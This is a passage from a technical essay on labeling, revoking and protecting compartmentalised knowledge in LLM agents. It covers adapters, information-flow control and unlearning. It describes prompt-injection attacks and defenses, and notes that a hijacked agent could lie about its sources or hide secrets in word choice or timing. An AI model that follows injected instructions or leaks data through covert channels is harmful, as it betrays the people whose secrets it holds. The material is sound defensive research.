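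Denning pointed out that raising a file's label can also reveal information, because the file may disappear from a user's view. If the log script vanished from the engineer's folder, the engineer would know that the script had been in contact with something restricted.

In a later volume of *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell (1974) offered an early remedy, which was to let a program work at a current level below its full clearance. The program can then edit files at that level, read those below and add to those above. The laboratory can do the same with its agent by running a separate session for each task, and anyone could read the reports from a session with no restricted adapters or documents. Separate sessions don't help with a bug that the agent discovers while working on chip plans, because lowering the session's level wouldn't erase what the agent has already read.

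### How adapters simplify the label

Separate adapters make the last term of the equation easy to calculate. The gateway logs which adapter files it loaded, and all the training records for a compartment's adapter have the same label. The operator therefore knows what the weights contribute without examining the answer. If the agent writes its bug report using only the base model, the weights contribute nothing.

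Wutschitz and colleagues' argument implies that every answer from a single model trained on all ten compartments should carry all ten labels, even with a password or capability-gated deployment.

Choosing adapters automatically complicates the label slightly. SEQR's choice, for example, depends on the outputs of all the permitted adapters, so strict non-interference requires the answer to carry all of their labels. The gateway can avoid this by loading a fixed set of adapters for each task.

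The join is also only as reliable as its input labels. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may read this week's calendar but not next week's. If an entry this week is marked "weekly", the agent learns about next week anyway.

### Keeping an agent's label low

Most recent work on labels for AI agents aims to stop prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that an agent reads. *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) describes an early system that labels information as trusted or untrusted and keeps untrusted information out of the agent's planning.

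*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, a system that tracks trust and secrecy together. It can represent secrecy as a list of permitted readers. If Ana, Ben and Chen may read one document and Ben, Chen and Dora may read another, only Ben and Chen may read text based on both. Before the agent sends a message, the system can check whether every recipient is on the list.

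FIDES keeps labels low by hiding data from the model that plans the agent's actions. When a tool returns restricted text, the system stores the text in a variable and gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner can still pass the variable to another tool, so an agent could forward a chip specification to a chip designer without reading it. If the planner needs information about the hidden text, it can query a second, isolated model, whose answer also goes into a variable. The system can limit that answer to yes or no, which reveals at most one bit, and a policy can allow the planner to see it.

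Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated office tasks. Prompt injections succeeded 152 times against a basic agent without label checks, but none succeeded against the basic agent or FIDES when checks were on. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
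| Basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The checks cut the basic agent's average completion rate across the four settings from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. FIDES did better with o1, a stronger reasoning model, so the drop would probably be smaller with current models. The results are less informative about secrets than about attacks, because FIDES hid data in these tests only when it was untrusted, not when it was confidential.

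FIDES also treats the model as public. This is reasonable for a base model, but a planner that uses the chip-plans adapter could reveal chip plans without reading any documents. The operator would have to start the session with the adapter's label, and everything the planner wrote would inherit it. It would be better to run the planner on the base model and load adapters only in the isolated model. The planner would lose some expertise, but its own messages would not inherit the adapter's label.

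Costa and colleagues rejected full non-interference as too restrictive, because an agent that had read any secret could hardly use a tool whose effects outsiders can see. They chose a weaker guarantee, explicit secrecy, which stops the agent from passing on secret data directly but allows implicit flows. Someone who can see which tools the agent uses might therefore still infer something about the secret data, as with the missing ticket.

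Later designs deal with some of these flows. *SPA* (2026) checks an agent's plan before running it. If a step runs only when a condition is true, the step inherits the condition's label, so a ticket that depends on the delivery date would have the chip-plans label. It also carries labels from one user request to the next. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) formally guarantees a probabilistic version of non-interference for agent programs, but the guarantee does not cover what an observer could learn from whether a program finishes.

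Agents can also help keep their own labels low. The planner in FIDES isn't given the security policies, so it sometimes reads restricted data unnecessarily and then can't finish the task. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) gave the agent the labels and policies that applied and required it to justify opening a variable. On AgentDojo, this reduced how often a person had to step in by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES.

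*Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) extends tracking to the command line, where agents do much of their programming. The system monitors the files each command opens and the servers it contacts, and stores a label with every file the command writes. The label is still there when a new session opens the file weeks later. Even a request to read a web page counts as sending data, because the address could contain a secret.

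FLOWSH labels files conservatively. It treats opening a file as reading all of it, and it gives every file a command writes the labels of everything the command read, even if the command opened a secret file last. If a command that writes a bug report also searches a folder of chip plans, the report gets the chip-plans label. Agents should therefore use separate commands for separate jobs.

### Dropping labels that made no difference

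Another way to lower the bug report's label is to find out whether the agent needed the secrets to write it. Siddiqui and colleagues developed a method that does this for documents in the prompt. Suppose the prompt contained the crash log, which all staff may read, and a restricted chip specification. The system removes the specification and measures how much less likely the model now finds the original report. If $C$ is the full set of documents and $C'$ the reduced set, the system accepts the reduced set when

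$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, C') - \mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x, C) \le \lambda,$$

where PPL is perplexity and $\lambda$ is a fixed tolerance. It then discards the original report, runs the model again on $C'$ alone, and releases the new report with the lower label.

The second run makes the method safe even when the test is wrong. If the system removes a document that mattered, the new answer may be worse, but the model can't copy text that it no longer has.

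In a test with invented personal records, each prompt contained 14 documents, each with a different label. The system found exactly the right labels for 86% of questions, using versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion and 70 billion weights. In a harder test on pairs of news articles, the system lowered the label in 57% of the cases where this was possible with the smaller model, and in 39% with the larger one. Roughly a fifth of the times it lowered the label, it had dropped an article that the answer needed.

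The same test should work for adapters. The laboratory could rerun the agent's request on the base model with only the crash log, and would probably get an equally good bug report that everyone may read. With three compartments, there are only seven smaller labels to try, but the number of runs can grow exponentially as compartments are added.

The method still leaves a small implicit flow, because the system reads the secret documents to decide whether they matter. A colleague who receives a report with a low label learns that the chip plans made little difference to it. This is usually harmless, but it means the method doesn't satisfy strict non-interference.

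Asking the model which documents it used worked badly. In the test with personal records, the smaller model named exactly the right documents for 1.6% of questions and the larger one for 12.7%. Current models would surely do better, but a hijacked model could give a false answer, and this shortcut has no second run to catch the error.

*GIF* (2026) proposes measuring influence directly, by making small changes to the internal representation of each part of the input and calculating how much the output probabilities shift. An operator could then ignore inputs whose influence is below a threshold when labeling the answer. This is riskier for short secrets, because a one-word answer about a supplier can matter a great deal even if it barely changes the rest of a long report. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls tracking labels through language models an open problem and says that,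 for now, the only option is to assume the output carries the labels of all the inputs.

### Lowering a label on purpose

Some useful answers depend on secrets. The researcher may need to know whether a planned run will fit on the new chips, which the agent can work out only from the chip plans. Someone must then decide to release the answer with a lower label, which is called declassification.

Bell allowed for trusted programs that were exempt from the ban on writing down, but only if someone had demonstrated that they wouldn't leak. Nobody can currently demonstrate this for a language model, so the decision to give its answer a lower label has to come from a person or a separate check.

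People are a weak safeguard when they have to make too many decisions. Kim and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users approve about 93% of the permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code, and pay less attention as requests accumulate. A reviewer who almost always clicks "yes" will easily miss a harmful request, though the high rate doesn't prove carelessness, since many of the requests were probably harmless. FLOWSH needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office-style work, and 22.5 times fewer on a programming benchmark, than a permissive sandbox that asked for approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety. However, the agent's task completion rate was 8 to 10 percentage points lower with FLOWSH.

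When an untrusted email lists ten jobs, the agent designed by Kolluri and colleagues can ask the user to mark the email as trusted once instead of approving each job separately. They deliberately did not let the agent ask the user to lower the label on secret data, because whether a release is appropriate depends on the situation. The laboratory should likewise have a person approve a particular answer for particular readers instead of lowering the label on the chip plans.

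A reviewer also can't see everything a message might convey. A compromised agent could encode a secret in its choice of words or the timing of its messages. This is a known limit of output labels, and Denning's model and the one by Costa and colleagues both leave out such hidden channels.

Automatic classifiers can read far more text than people can, but at that volume even a small error rate produces many mistakes. Suppose the laboratory's agents write 10,000 reports a month, of which 100 contain a secret, and a classifier judges 95% of each kind correctly. It would release five reports that contain secrets and hold back 495 harmless ones. A stricter threshold would release fewer secrets but hold back more harmless reports.

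The Pentagon will soon test automation on a much larger version of this problem. In *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, Lawrence (2026) reports that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a pilot on 5 October 2026, to start on a small scale within six months. It will use the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI tools the Air Force developed. If the pilot succeeds, the system is meant to become the single authoritative reference for the department's original classification decisions. Specially designated officials have historically made these decisions.

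The current process relies on hundreds of officials using outdated software. According to an Air Force notice, this leads to high error rates and frequent over-classification, and the backlog of paper documents is about 140 million pages. The pilot, which has no results yet, concerns how the department classifies information in general, not how to label a chatbot's answer, but better labels on source documents would also make the join more accurate.

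Josh Wallin, a defence researcher at the Center for a New American Security, told Lawrence that too low a label can expose a capability or plan to an adversary, while too high a label can keep information from allies who need it. Wallin also warned that AI could make mistakes faster than people, and that an adversary could piece together a secret from several documents that each seemed safe to release.

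If the laboratory labels an answer too low, a single sentence could reveal a chip design, or that sentence could end up in the training data for a later model. A label that is too high delays a repair, and if this happens often, staff will ask for broader clearances to do their jobs, which weakens the compartments. The laboratory can lower an excessive label the next day, but it can't take back a secret that someone has read. Routine text such as the bug report should therefore get its low label from a second run without the secrets, so that people review only the few answers that need it.

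## Revoking access by deleting an adapter or by unlearning

When a researcher leaves the chip project, the laboratory has to stop giving that person answers based on the chip plans. This takes seconds, because the laboratory only has to change that person's access rights. When a supplier ends its contract and demands that its data be erased, the laboratory has to remove whatever the system learned from the supplier's files. This means changing the trained weights, and how hard that is depends on how the laboratory trained them.

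### Withdrawing a person's access

With separate adapters, an administrator can remove chip plans from a researcher's clearance, and the gateway then stops loading the chip-plan adapter for that researcher. The weights and everyone else's answers stay the same. Vanagas and colleagues note that computer protection researchers have held since the 1970s that a system should be able to revoke one user's right without altering that right for others.

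A shared key that the model learned in training, like SudoLM's, is harder to revoke. To shut out one person who knows it, the laboratory would have to retrain the model with a new key and give that key to everyone else. The laboratory could avoid this by having the gateway add the key to each request, so that users never see it.

The change also has to apply to sessions already open. An agent's session that began earlier may still have the chip-plans adapter loaded, and its conversation may already quote the plans. The gateway should therefore check the clearance at every request and close any session that exceeds it.

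None of this removes the chip plans from the system, which is fine while other people still need them. But the organisation has to remove them if it loses its right to the data through a law, a court order or the end of a licence. Fleshman and colleagues give the example of The Stack, a public collection of source code. Programmers can have their code left out of future versions, but this doesn't affect models trained on earlier versions.

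### Why deleting an adapter is exact

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, set a strict standard for removal. Let $D$ be the data that stays and $d$ the data to remove. Removal is exact if

$$P\bigl[\text{unlearn}(\text{train}(D \cup d),\, d) = M\bigr] = P\bigl[\text{train}(D) = M\bigr] \quad \text{for every model } M.$$

In other words, training on everything and then removing $d$ must produce the same distribution of models as never training on $d$. The definition uses probabilities because training involves random choices, so two runs on the same data can produce different weights.

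Deleting a separate adapter meets this standard. Training on the chip plans changed only that adapter, so deleting it leaves the laboratory with the same files it would have had if the plans had never existed. This assumes that no other compartment contains passages copied from the plans. The laboratory also has to refit any retriever that used samples of the plans, as AdapterSwap's retriever used samples of its data.

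If only one document must be removed, the laboratory retrains that compartment's adapter without the document. Fleshman and colleagues checked the result by repeating their page-completion test on the removed pages. The table lists the perplexities.

| Base model | Before removal | After retraining without the page |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 2.9 | 13.4 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.7 | 25.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.8 | 11.9 |
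| Mistral-7B | 1.4 | 15.4 |

The models no longer had the pages memorized, but they retained some related information. All four still did better than in the access-control test, where they used an adapter for a different website. This is probably because the retrained adapter still learned the site's style and recurring facts from its other pages. If a dozen files in the chip compartment give the same delivery date, retraining without one of them won't remove the date.

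Retraining one adapter was up to 80 times faster than retraining on the whole collection. Total training time hardly depended on how many parts the researchers divided the data into, so the speedup roughly equals the number of parts when they are the same size. With ten compartments of similar size, the laboratory should expect retraining one to be about ten times faster. Splitting each compartment into eight would raise the speedup to about 80 times, but answers to questions that need several parts would then be worse because combining adapters gives poor results.

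### Sharded retraining

AdapterSwap applies an older idea to language models. Bourtoule and colleagues called their version SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training. SISA divides the data at random into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers, for instance by majority vote. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices and saves the model before each new slice. To remove a record, the operator goes back to the last model saved before the record's slice was added and retrains from there without the record.

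With 20 shards of 50 slices each, this made removal 4.63 times faster than full retraining for eight requests on a dataset of shopping records, and 2.45 times faster for 18 requests on images of house numbers. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder set of images, removal was only 1.36 times faster for 39 requests, and accuracy fell by 19 points. Starting from a pretrained model reduced that loss to about two points.

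Random sharding helps less as requests accumulate. If 18 requests fall at random on 20 shards, they hit about 12 shards on average. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stopped helping once there were about three times as many requests as shards, so they also tested a version that groups together the records likely to be withdrawn. Compartments already group records this way, because the supplier's files mostly share one label and one adapter.

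*DP2Unlearning* (2025) points out that more shards also make a SISA system slower, because every shard's model takes part in every answer, and less accurate, because each model has learned from less data. A gateway that loads only the relevant adapter avoids the slowdown but not the loss of accuracy.

### The cost of withdrawing one compartment

Suppose the laboratory uses 30 clearances, each covering three compartments, and each compartment appears in nine clearances. In the table, one unit of training is the computation needed to train on one compartment.

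| How the laboratory combines compartments | Withdraw the chip plans | Remove one document from them |
|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters, loaded singly or averaged on request | 0 | 1 |
| Adapters merged in advance, with the originals kept | 0, but rebuild 9 merged adapters | 1, and rebuild 9 merged adapters |
| An adapter trained jointly for each clearance | 18 | 27 |
| One model trained on all ten compartments | 9 | 10 |

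Joint training takes a lot of computation here because the laboratory has to retrain nine adapters, each on its two remaining compartments. If it had trained an adapter for every combination, it would only have to delete files, since the adapters for the remaining clearances would already exist. The last row understates the computation needed if the shared model is fully fine-tuned, because each unit then takes more computation than it does for an adapter.

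The second row depends on keeping the original adapters. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, studied systems that discard them to save space, with up to 2,500 models merged into one. If the merged update $\overline{\Delta W}$ is a plain average of $k$ updates, the operator can still remove update $i$ exactly by subtraction:

$$\overline{\Delta W}_{\text{new}} = \frac{k\,\overline{\Delta W} - \Delta W_i}{k-1}.$$

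But the operator first has to recreate $\Delta W_i$ by repeating its training with the same data, random seeds, software and hardware. A laboratory can no longer do the subtraction if it has destroyed both the chip-plans adapter and its training data.

More elaborate merging methods make subtraction impossible. TIES, for example, uses all the adapters to determine whether each weight should go up or down, so removing one adapter can change the direction for some weights. Kuo and colleagues say that removal then requires retraining every remaining adapter. The laboratory can avoid this retraining by keeping its ten original adapters, which are small, and repeating the merge without the withdrawn one. It should do the same if it compressed the merged adapter, because subtraction is then only approximate.

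Kuo and colleagues' own method, SIFT-Masks, fixes a random sign for each weight before training. Each model may change a weight only in that direction, and a mask records which weights it changed. Applying a model's mask to the merged weights recovers much of the accuracy lost in merging, and removing a model still takes only one unit. However, the masked weights still include contributions from every other model that changed the same positions, so SIFT-Masks would not keep the laboratory's compartments apart.

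### Unlearning in a shared model

When the knowledge is spread through a shared model, removing it exactly requires retraining. Approximate unlearning is meant to avoid this by training the finished model a little further. The operator supplies a forget set, containing what the model should lose, and a retain set, containing what it should keep.

The simplest methods reverse ordinary training on the forget set. Gradient difference, for instance, minimises

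$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}},$$

where each $\mathcal{L}$ on the right is the model's prediction error on one set. This makes the forget texts less likely and, with a weight of $\alpha$, keeps the retain texts likely. The forget error can grow without limit, so too much training ruins the model. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) treats the forget answers as rejected replies in a bounded loss, which makes collapse less likely. Representation misdirection (RMU) instead disturbs the model's activations when it reads text on the forbidden subject. Other methods train the model to give wrong answers or to reply "I don't know".

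Subtracting what the chip plans contributed would be simpler, but joint training blends every compartment's contribution into one update. In *Unmerge*, Tang, Tan and Khanna (2026) estimate the forget set's contribution from the directions in which its activations lie, then subtract the estimate. They tested the method mainly on image classifiers, with a preliminary trial on a language model of three billion weights. The method is meant for whole concepts or classes and doesn't work for arbitrary sets of records, because their activations overlap too much with those of the other data.

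### Suppressed or erased

A model that no longer answers questions about the chip plans may still contain them. Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, tested this with multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology. The original model answered 64.4% correctly. The unlearning methods RMU and NPO reduced this to 29.9% and 29.5%, and ordinary training to refuse such questions reduced it to 27.9%, all close to the 25% expected from guessing. With access to the weights, the researchers then restored most or all of the lost accuracy in all three models. Their methods could not have taught the models the answers, so the knowledge must have still been there. The unlearned models had no clear advantage over the one trained to refuse.

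Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, make the distinction precise. If $Y$ is the answer to a question and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, the information is gone only if the two share no mutual information:

$$I\bigl(U(\theta);\,Y\bigr) = 0.$$

Someone who inspected the weights would then learn nothing about the answer. Deeb and Roger tested facts that a model could not infer from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. For facts learned in the original large-scale training, they recovered at least 88% of the accuracy after each of three unlearning methods.

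The laboratory's secrets would usually enter a model through fine-tuning, and unlearning worked better on knowledge added that way. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on random birthdays and then tried to remove them. RMU again left most of the knowledge recoverable, but the recovery rate was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. A model that had never been trained on the birthdays scored up to 31.2% on the same questions, so these two methods may have removed nearly everything, though this was only one dataset. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a model to hide birthdays it had learned by fine-tuning. Its accuracy on them was 35%, and the researchers quickly brought it back to 83%.

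*K-Bench* (Yu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that is closer to the laboratory's situation. The researchers trained an adapter on invented personal details of 5,000 people, merged it into the model, and then tried 20 published methods for removing the details of 1,000 of those people. None demonstrably removed them. Some methods left the details easy to obtain, some made the model unusable as an agent, and others produced a model that didn't match one retrained without the details. One method based on refusals resisted every extraction attempt in the test, but the researchers could not verify that the knowledge was gone.

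Only one method hid the chosen people while leaving the rest of the model's knowledge usable. It is a filter that recognises questions about those people and scrambles their names before they reach the model, without changing the weights. If the operator had kept the adapter separate, they could have deleted it and trained a new one on the other 4,000 people, with no doubt about the result.

Researchers are trying to make unlearning harder to reverse. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), one approach trains the model so that the removed knowledge stays unavailable even after the worst-case small change to its weights. Deeb and Roger tested RepNoise, an earlier method designed to resist retraining, and recovered as much knowledge from the treated model as from the original. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (May 2026) described the reasons for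 this weakness as still poorly understood.

Unlearning can also draw attention to the secret. The survey describes models in which words from the forget set became triggers, so that harmless questions containing those words got worse answers. An employee at the laboratory who noticed that the model answered poorly whenever a particular codename came up could guess that the codename mattered.

Part of the confusion arises because researchers use "unlearning" for both removal and suppression. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for example, presents an unlearning method that adds an adapter to block the unwanted knowledge, so removing the adapter restores the original model. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that the term should apply only to methods that aim to match retraining without the data. That is a sensible rule for contracts too. A supplier who asks for deletion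 should find out whether the laboratory retrained the model or only suppressed the knowledge.

### Proving a deletion

The supplier may also want evidence. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that the provider compare the model before and after unlearning. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens, they measure

$$G(x,y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log\frac{p_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

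A large $G$ on the supplier's data and a small $G$ on everything else would show that unlearning had changed the right part of the model's behaviour. None of the 11 methods the researchers tested met all four of their criteria: producing this pattern in $G$, removing the target knowledge, preserving other knowledge, and keeping outsiders from telling what had been removed.

Their remedy trains the model until $G$ reaches 6 on the deleted data, which makes each token about 400 times less likely on average. The system then generates answers with the original model and rejects any draft with a large $G$. This improved the scores, but the original model stays on the server and still holds the sensitive knowledge. A large $G$ proves only that the two models behave differently, not that the provider has erased anything.

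Weights can't prove it either, because training on different data can produce the same weights. The evidence has to come from training records. Abdullah X (2025), in *Unlearning at Scale*, logged the order of the examples, the random seeds and the learning rates during training. To remove examples, the system returned to a checkpoint from before their first use and repeated the rest of the run with blanks in their place. The result matched a separate run of the same procedure bit for bit, including all 2.8 billion weights of the largest model. An auditor with the log can repeat the calculation and compare the files.

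This replay is exact but often takes a lot of compute. If training passes over the data once in random order, removing one document means repeating half the run on average, and removing 99 scattered documents means repeating about 99% of it. With ten passes, as in AdapterSwap, every document appears in the first pass, so removing even one means repeating at least 90% of the run. Replay works only if the laboratory kept the log and checkpoints from the start.

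All this is much easier for an adapter, because the training run to repeat is short. If a whole compartment is removed, the laboratory doesn't need to repeat any run. It can show the auditor the training logs of the remaining adapters, which should contain no chip plans, and a record that it destroyed the compartment's adapter file.

### What deletion does not reach

Destroying the file does not remove its copies. The laboratory also has to find every merged or jointly trained adapter that includes the compartment, as well as backups and the checkpoints saved during training. It could prepare by encrypting all copies of each adapter with a key used for nothing else. Destroying the key would then make the backups unreadable, even those on lost tapes, but would not affect a copy that a thief had already decrypted.

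The same documents may also be in a search library, a saved prompt or an agent's notes, where changes to the weights have no effect. Yu and colleagues put invented personal details in such places instead of in the weights. They found no leak in standard unlearning tests, which examine only the weights. Yet an agent based on Llama-3.1-8B revealed the details in 22% to 86% of its runs, depending on where the details were stored. They often appeared in the agent's search results even when its final answer left them out.

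Models trained on the adapter's answers also keep what they learned. The laboratory can delete an agent's notes if their labels show that they draw on the chip plans. For staff who have read the plans, it has to rely on confidentiality agreements, as it would with paper files.

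## What a stolen or probed adapter gives away

Separate adapters keep everything the model learned from a compartment in one file, which makes that knowledge easy to delete but could also make it easier to steal. To get the chip plans out of a model trained on all ten compartments, a thief has to copy the whole model. With separate adapters, the thief may need only the chip-plans adapter, which is a tiny fraction of the model's size.

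### How small the file is

An adapter's size follows from the formula for low-rank updates, which adds $r(d_{\text{in}} + d_{\text{out}})$ weights for each adapted matrix. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers. Each has four attention matrices with 4,096 inputs and outputs, and three larger matrices that connect 4,096 numbers to 11,008. A rank-64 adapter on all of them has

$$32 \times 64 \times (4 \times 8{,}192 + 3 \times 15{,}104) \approx 160 \text{ million weights.}$$

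The example here is a hypothetical model with 100 billion weights, 80 layers, a width of 10,240, and two large matrices per layer that connect 10,240 numbers to 40,960. The file sizes below are calculated at two bytes per weight.

| Base model | Adapter | Share of base weights | Adapter file | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Rank 32, attention only | 0.50% | 67 MB | 13.5 GB |
| Llama-2-7B | Rank 64, all linear layers | 2.4% | 320 MB | 13.5 GB |
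| 100 billion weights | Rank 32, attention only | 0.21% | 0.42 GB | 201 GB |
| 100 billion weights | Rank 64, all linear layers | 0.94% | 1.9 GB | 201 GB |

The two 7B rows use the settings from AdapterSwap (Fleshman et al.), which reports that less than 0.1% of weights need retraining after a deletion. That figure doesn't fit the paper's stated ranks. On Llama 2, an adapter on all linear layers would stay below 0.1% only at rank 1 or 2. The true shares are 5 to 24 times larger, but still small enough that retraining takes little compute.

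Laboratories can slow the theft of a large model by limiting how much data may leave their servers. Suppose a thief can send out 10 GB a day without raising an alarm. Copying the 100-billion-weight model would take 20 days, which gives the security team time to notice, but copying its largest adapter would take only four and a half hours. To make copying the adapter take 20 days too, the laboratory would have to cap outgoing data at about 94 MB a day, and ordinary work would probably exceed that.

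However, the comparison with the full model makes adapters look riskier than they are, because the documents they learn from are small too. Fleshman and colleagues trained each adapter on an average of about 50,700 web pages. If a page has 4,000 characters of text, that is about 200 MB, less than the 320 MB adapter. A thief who could reach the chip-plans folder would do better to copy the folder, which is probably smaller and contains every document in full. The adapter matters because it is a second copy of the secrets, stored on the servers that run the model, where different engineers have access, so the laboratory has to guard those servers as carefully as the folder.

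### Whether the thief also has the base model

An adapter is a set of corrections to particular weights, so it is of little use without the base model it was trained on. If the laboratory has never released that model, the thief has to steal the 201 GB base model as well as the 1.9 GB adapter, and the limit on outgoing data becomes useful again. But a single theft of the base model removes this protection from every compartment, and each new adapter then takes a few hours to steal.

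If the base model is open, the thief can download it and use the stolen adapter immediately. But an open model from another developer is also the safest base in one respect, because its training data can't include the laboratory's own secrets unless they have already leaked.

Merging an adapter into the base weights doesn't hide it, because anyone with both the merged model and the original can subtract one from the other to recover the update. A thief may not need the original. *LoREnc* (Ahn, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that recovered a base model's weights from a collection of models made by merging different adapters into it. A thief who stole a laboratory's ten merged models, one for each compartment, could therefore recover the base model and all ten updates.

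### Encryption and protected hardware

An adapter's small size also makes it easier to protect. The laboratory can encrypt each adapter file with a separate key and decrypt it only when a cleared user starts a session, which takes about a second for a file of a few hundred megabytes. Someone who steals a disk or a backup then can't read the adapters stored on it.

Ordinary encryption stops protecting the adapter once the server loads it, because the server must decrypt the weights to compute an answer. An administrator who can read the server's memory can then copy them. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by running the model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of memory that even the machine's own operating system can't read. Before a key server releases the adapter's key, it checks a signed report from the hardware that identifies the software running inside.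 If an engineer has altered that software to write adapters to disk, the report doesn't match the approved version and the key server withholds the key. The protection depends on the chip maker and on the approved software having no flaws.

A whole model often doesn't fit in the protected hardware of a small device. Ahn and colleagues designed LoREnc for phones, where the owner can inspect the memory, and keep only a small part of the weights in protected hardware. For each matrix $W$ in the base model, they find the few directions in which it acts most strongly and remove that component, $L$. What remains, $\tilde W = W - L$, no longer works as a model. They then add $L$ to the adapter's update $BA$ and split the sum in two:

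$$L + BA = K + R, \qquad \tilde W + K + R = W + BA.$$

$K$ contains the strongest directions of the sum and acts as the key. The protected hardware holds $K$, while $\tilde W$ and $R$ are in ordinary storage. An authorised device adds all three and gets the same result as the original model with its adapter.

The method added little overhead. With four directions removed from each matrix, it increased the number of weights in the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 by 0.19% and the computation by 0.40%. On a commercial smartphone, one block of that model ran 0.22% slower. Without the key, Llama 3's perplexity rose by 8,793, meaning it produced gibberish.

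The protection is weaker than the word "encryption" suggests, and Ahn and colleagues aim for practical resistance rather than a cryptographic guarantee. The damage had lowered the image generator's score for matching pictures to descriptions from 0.267 to 0.118. When they tried to repair the model by training it on 100,000 examples, the score rose to 0.231. They describe this as far below the original, but the training recovered about three-quarters of the loss.

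LoREnc also protects the wrong part for the laboratory. The strongest directions of a base matrix are usually much stronger than anything in an adapter, so $K$ will consist mostly of $L$. Most of what the adapter learned from the chip plans would then be in $R$, which is in ordinary storage. A thief with an intact copy of the base model could probably attach $R$ to it and recover much of the compartment's knowledge. The design depends on nobody outside having the original weights, so it suits a company that wants to protect its base model. A laboratory that wants to protect the adapter should encrypt the whole file and, if it doesn't trust the server's administrators, run the model in protected hardware.

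### How much an adapter can hold

The damage from a theft also depends on how much of the compartment the adapter memorised. *How LoRA Remembers?* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented names and phone numbers, which a model can't guess. The researchers put adapters on a single layer of Qwen3-8B and trained them for hundreds of passes on lists of about 100 to 3,200 numbers. On average, the adapters recalled 2% of the numbers perfectly at rank 1, 56% at rank 8 and all of them at rank 64.

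Llama-3.1-8B recalled only 59% of the numbers at rank 64, though its lists were two and a half times as long. Training that concentrated on tokens the model hadn't yet learned raised recall to 100% at the same rank. A low recall rate under one training method therefore doesn't show that the adapter is too small to hold the secrets.

They also found that a model could predict a text well on average and still fail to reproduce it. A model that always picks the most likely next token is certain to pick the right one when that token's probability is above 0.5, but a single token below that level can send the rest of the answer off course. This only partly hinders a thief, who can't order a part using a number with one wrong digit but can still learn a training method from a description with one wrong word.

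Back and colleagues found that recall dropped once they gave an adapter more facts than its rank could hold. With the total number of weights fixed, several small adapters remembered more of a 64,000-token phone book than one large adapter, provided that the system always picked the right small adapter. For the laboratory, splitting a large compartment this way could improve recall and reduce what a thief gets from any one file. The split helps against theft only if each file has its own key, since otherwise someone who can decrypt one file can decrypt them all.

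### Adapters compared with full fine-tuning

Several studies conclude that adapters leak less than full fine-tuning. In *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, Wang and Li (2025) trained four sizes of GPT-2 on scientific papers, had each model write 1,000 texts, and searched those texts for copied material. When each paper appeared 20 times in the training data, more than half of the texts from the fully fine-tuned model contained paraphrased copies. With a rank-16 adapter, copying stayed close to zero no matter how often the papers were repeated.

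*Mitigating Unintended Memorization with LoRA in Federated Learning for LLMs* (2025) studied models trained on medical records by several parties who kept their data apart. Adapters reduced word-for-word copying by up to a factor of ten with almost no loss of accuracy, but the benefit was much smaller for Mistral-7B than for Llama-2-7B. Adapters did not eliminate copying, which rose when records were repeated and when the attacker supplied more of the original text.

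These results are encouraging for a company that wants a model to learn a writing style from private records, but less reassuring for a compartment, where the adapter has to teach the model facts. Wang and Li tested what their models revealed when writing without a prompt, whereas a curious colleague would ask about the chip by its codename. They acknowledge that stronger extraction methods might recover more. They also used the same learning rate for both kinds of training, which may have left the adapters less thoroughly trained.

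Settings that make an adapter more useful also tend to make it leak more. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) found that raising $\alpha$, which sets the strength of the update, generally maintained or improved the model's usefulness but reduced privacy. Back and colleagues more than doubled Llama's score on questions about recent papers by training on question-and-answer pairs, summaries and rewritten versions as well as the original text. A laboratory would want to copy that approach, but it would make a stolen adapter as useful to the thief as to the staff.

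So adapters probably seem safer in large part because they learn less. A fairer comparison would train both kinds of model until they answered questions about the compartment equally well, then measure how much each leaks.

### What membership inference tells a thief

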